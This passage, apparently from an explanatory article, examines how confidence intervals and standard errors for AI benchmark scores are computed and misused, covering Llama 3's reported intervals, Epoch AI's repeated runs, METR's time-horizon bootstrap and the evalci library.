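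The checks by Bowyer and colleagues don't show how much this matters. They repeated the clustered simulation with other distributions for the accuracy, and the Bayesian intervals' coverage stayed close to the right level, but they didn't report changing the distribution of $d$. They also write that they know of no readily available frequentist method for such data, but they didn't test the t-based and bias-reduced corrections that econometricians use when there are few clusters. These might have closed some of the gap, though they too give a standard error of zero for a perfect score. An analyst who uses the beta-binomial model should therefore base the prior for $d$ on earlier results from similar questions where possible, and show how the interval changes under weaker and stronger clustering.

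## How published scores and evaluation software compute error bars

Few developers reported error bars on benchmark scores in 2024, when Meta released its Llama 3 language models. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), did so for many scores, giving 95% confidence intervals based on the naive formula for 0/1 scores, $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. Meta's researchers omitted intervals for scores that aren't simple averages. They described the rest as lower bounds on the total variation, because the choice of questions isn't the only source of variation.

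### The Llama 3 intervals are wrong in both directions

Miller points out that the intervals are probably too narrow for reading-comprehension benchmarks. Miller's measured ratios for other models suggest that they are too narrow by a factor of about 1.1 on RACE-H and 3 on DROP.

The intervals are too wide for scores that give partial credit, such as F1, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. If every score $s$ lies between 0 and 1, then $s^2 \le s$, so

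$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{E}[s^2]-\mu^2 \le \mu-\mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$$

The two sides are equal only if every score is 0 or 1. Suppose a model gets full marks on 60% of questions, half marks on 20% and nothing on the rest. Its scores have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.16, but the formula assumes a variance of 0.21, which makes the interval 15% too wide. On a reading benchmark with F1 scores, this excess width partly offsets the effect of shared passages. It is unlikely to cancel a threefold error, because the formula would have to overstate the variance by a factor of nine.

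The intervals also make comparisons between models look less certain than they are. On a Java version of the coding test HumanEval, Llama 3 405B scored 80.4% ± 6.2 and Llama 3 70B scored 72.2% ± 7.0. Combining the margins as if the models had answered different questions gives ±9.4 points for the gap, which would make the 8.2-point lead insignificant. But by Wang's rule, the paired margin is about the same as the margin for a single score, which is 6 or 7 points here, so the lead is probably significant.

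Meta released its evaluation data for public benchmarks, which should let readers calculate paired and clustered errors for the Llama models. Comparisons with other companies' models are harder because Meta used the best score it could find or reproduce for them, and readers can't calculate a paired error from a published average without results on each question.

### Nine models on MMLU

Chandrahas (2026) describes the Python library *evalci* in a paper of the same name, and tried to test the Llama 3 report's rankings there from the averages alone. The report lists nine models' scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU, from 69.4% to 89.9%. Chandrahas generated 14,042 right-or-wrong answers for each model to match its score, then ran unpaired tests on all 36 pairs with Holm's correction. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant,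 each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

Chandrahas notes that a paired test would be more powerful and treats three as an upper bound on the number of nonsignificant gaps. Pairing would probably make all three significant, because under Wang's rule their standard errors shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ and the adjusted p-values fall to roughly 0.003.

Three is not a strict upper bound, though, because these MMLU scores are not simple averages. Meta calculated the accuracy in each subject and then averaged over subjects. For $G$ fixed subjects with accuracy $p_g$ on $n_g$ independent questions, the standard error is

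$$SE = \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sum_g\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}}$$

When a score gives small subjects as much weight as large ones, its standard error is usually larger than the simple formula gives. With two subjects of 100 and 900 questions and 80% accuracy on both, the standard error is 2.1 points instead of 1.3. The imbalance in subject sizes on MMLU would have to be substantial to cancel the benefit of pairing, but determining whether it does requires the results on each question.

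### Epoch AI's repeated runs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs several benchmarks itself and plots each score with an error bar extending one standard error either side. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on the maths benchmark MATH Level 5.

One published result gives a good indication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.55 ± 0.03 over 16 runs on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Pooling all 3,168 answers as independent observations would give a standard error of 0.009, so Epoch AI evidently didn't do that. An error of 0.03 is about what one would expect from averaging the 16 answers to each question first, which is the right method for a claim about new questions. (The standard deviation between runs could be of similar size, so this one figure doesn't prove which method Epoch AI used.)

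Anthropic had reported 65% for the same model and benchmark, which is more than three standard errors from Epoch AI's score. Epoch AI attributes such discrepancies to differences in evaluation settings. The error bar describes how much the score would vary with other questions under Epoch AI's settings, so it does not account for differences in settings when a reader compares scores from two evaluators.

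Public logs for GPQA Diamond include the score for each answer, so readers can run a paired test, though collecting the scores is laborious because a CAPTCHA blocks bots. The logs are unavailable for MATH Level 5 and cover only ten public questions for FrontierMath, so readers can't run paired or clustered tests on either full benchmark.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model by its time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ follows the curve

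$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both from about 230 tasks in 80 families of similar tasks, usually with eight attempts per task.

The error in $h$ has no simple formula, so METR estimates it with a bootstrap. It resamples whole families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task, and refits the curve. This avoids treating tasks in the same family, or repeated attempts at the same task, as independent. The resulting 95% intervals often extend by a factor of two above and below the estimate.

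If anything, this procedure overstates the sampling error. Resampling whole families already captures the variation between tasks and attempts within them, and the later steps count some of it again. For a plain average over families of three tasks, with eight attempts per task and variances of 0.05 between families, 0.05 between tasks and 0.10 between attempts, the standard error is about 12% too large. The effect on a fitted time horizon could differ.

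The intervals don't include uncertainty about which curve to fit. When METR tried other reasonable curves, recent models' time horizons fell by up to 35% but usually stayed within the published intervals. A few tasks can change an estimate just as much. Removing the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks.

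METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so the intervals are not designed for comparing models. To compare two models, an analyst should draw the same task families for both in each resample and calculate the ratio of their horizons. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows each model's success rate on every task. These rates are enough for a rough paired comparison by task, but a clustered comparison also requires knowing which tasks belong to the same family.

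### Error bars that leave out the questions

Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) informally surveys how developers label their charts. Scale AI plots scores with a margin that it calls only a "range". Anthropic has labelled some results with "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals.

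The wording of Anthropic's label suggests that the bars include answer noise but not question sampling noise, because resampling answers within each problem keeps the problems fixed. The bars would be suitable for a claim about those exact problems but too short for a claim about new ones. Scale AI's label doesn't provide enough information to tell whether its bars are too short, too long or about right.

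Resampling only a few answers per problem also makes the error bars slightly too short, even when the set of problems is treated as fixed. With $K$ answers per problem, the bootstrap variance averages $(K-1)/K$ times the true variance, so with five answers the standard error is about 11% too small.

The website Digital Applied (2026) analysed the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks. According to its analysis, Anthropic averaged most coding scores over five trials and took competitors' scores from the competitors' own system cards. Readers can't run a paired test without the competitors' results on each question, and different test settings could account for part of any gap in scores.

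In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model's net accuracy on factual questions as slightly below that of Mythos 5, "within error bars". The choice of variance formula matters a lot for such a score. If net accuracy is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, each question scores 1, 0 or −1. A model with 50% right, 30% wrong and 20% unanswered has a net accuracy of 20% and a per-question variance of 0.76. The formula for 0/1 scores, p(1 − p), would give 0.16 with p = 0.2, making the standard error less than half the correct size.

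### Judging a gap by whether the bars overlap

Arawjo recommends plotting 95% intervals because readers tend to assume that any gap between error bars means the difference is almost certainly real. A bar that extends one standard error on either side of the measured score contains the true score only about 68% of the time.

When error bars are used to compare two models, their meaning also depends on whether the models answered the same questions. The table gives the p-value for the gap between two models' scores when their bars are equally long and just touch. It uses the unpaired formula for different questions and Wang's rule for the same questions.

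| Bars that just touch | p-value with different questions | p-value with the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error either side | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 95% intervals | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

Checking whether two one-standard-error bars are separated by a gap happens to be close to a paired test at the 5% level. This works only if the questions are independent, each gets one answer scored 0 or 1, and the bars include question sampling noise. Requiring a gap between 95% intervals would miss many real differences.

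Wang explains that error bars on individual models can't be right for every pair of models. Two versions of one model may agree on nearly every question while both often disagree with a third model, so the gap between the two versions has a much smaller standard error than the gap between either version and the third model. Wang therefore objects to the leaderboards for CRUXEval and Chatbot Arena, which calculated each model's interval relative to one fixed baseline model. Readers can use such an interval to compare a model with the baseline, but not to compare two other models.

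### What the software calculates

Inspect, the framework Epoch AI uses, has a built-in `stderr()` function. Miller reports that it applies the general formula based on the sample variance, so it handles partial credit correctly. OpenAI's Evals framework uses a bootstrap, which gives about the same answer for an average of many independent scores. Neither calculation accounts for questions that share a passage unless the analyst specifies which ones do, because a list of scores doesn't contain that information.

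Evalci can read question-level results from two other common tools, the Language Model Evaluation Harness and HELM, so their users don't have to rely on error bars from the original run. It offers Wilson intervals for 0/1 scores, McNemar's test and other paired tests, and corrections for multiple comparisons. A separate function, `cluster_ci`, resamples whole clusters, which can be passages or sets of repeated answers. (Chandrahas attributes Miller's threefold increase in the standard error to repeated answers, but it came from DROP questions that share passages.)

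The paired tests in evalci treat each question as independent. The default permutation test, for example, flips the sign of each question's score difference at random, although differences for questions about the same passage may tend to have the same sign. On DROP, an analyst should be able to avoid assuming independence within a passage by subtracting one model's scores from the other's and passing the differences to `cluster_ci`, with passages as the clusters.

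Chandrahas checked most of the library's methods against established software, but the check on bootstrap coverage used only 200 simulated datasets. If the true coverage were 95%, the measured coverage would typically fall between 92% and 98%, so this check could miss a modest shortfall.

### How many papers report any uncertainty?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Only 16.0% of them, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers came from the proceedings of six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search found 2,189 candidates, a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection.

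The figure is approximate because most papers had one main reviewer. A second reviewer assessed 46 of them, and agreement across all the review questions was only moderate. The sample also excludes benchmarks and model reports that companies published outside these conferences, so it doesn't measure current practice at the leading developers.

A paper can count towards the 16% without using the right standard error. For example, Bean and colleagues credit the maths benchmark GSM8K with reporting standard deviations over multiple runs, but every run used the same questions, so those figures exclude question sampling noise. The other 84% of papers report no error, though readers can sometimes calculate one. If the questions are independent and scored 0 or 1, readers need only the average and the number of questions. A clustered standard error requires the score on each question and a label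 for its source.
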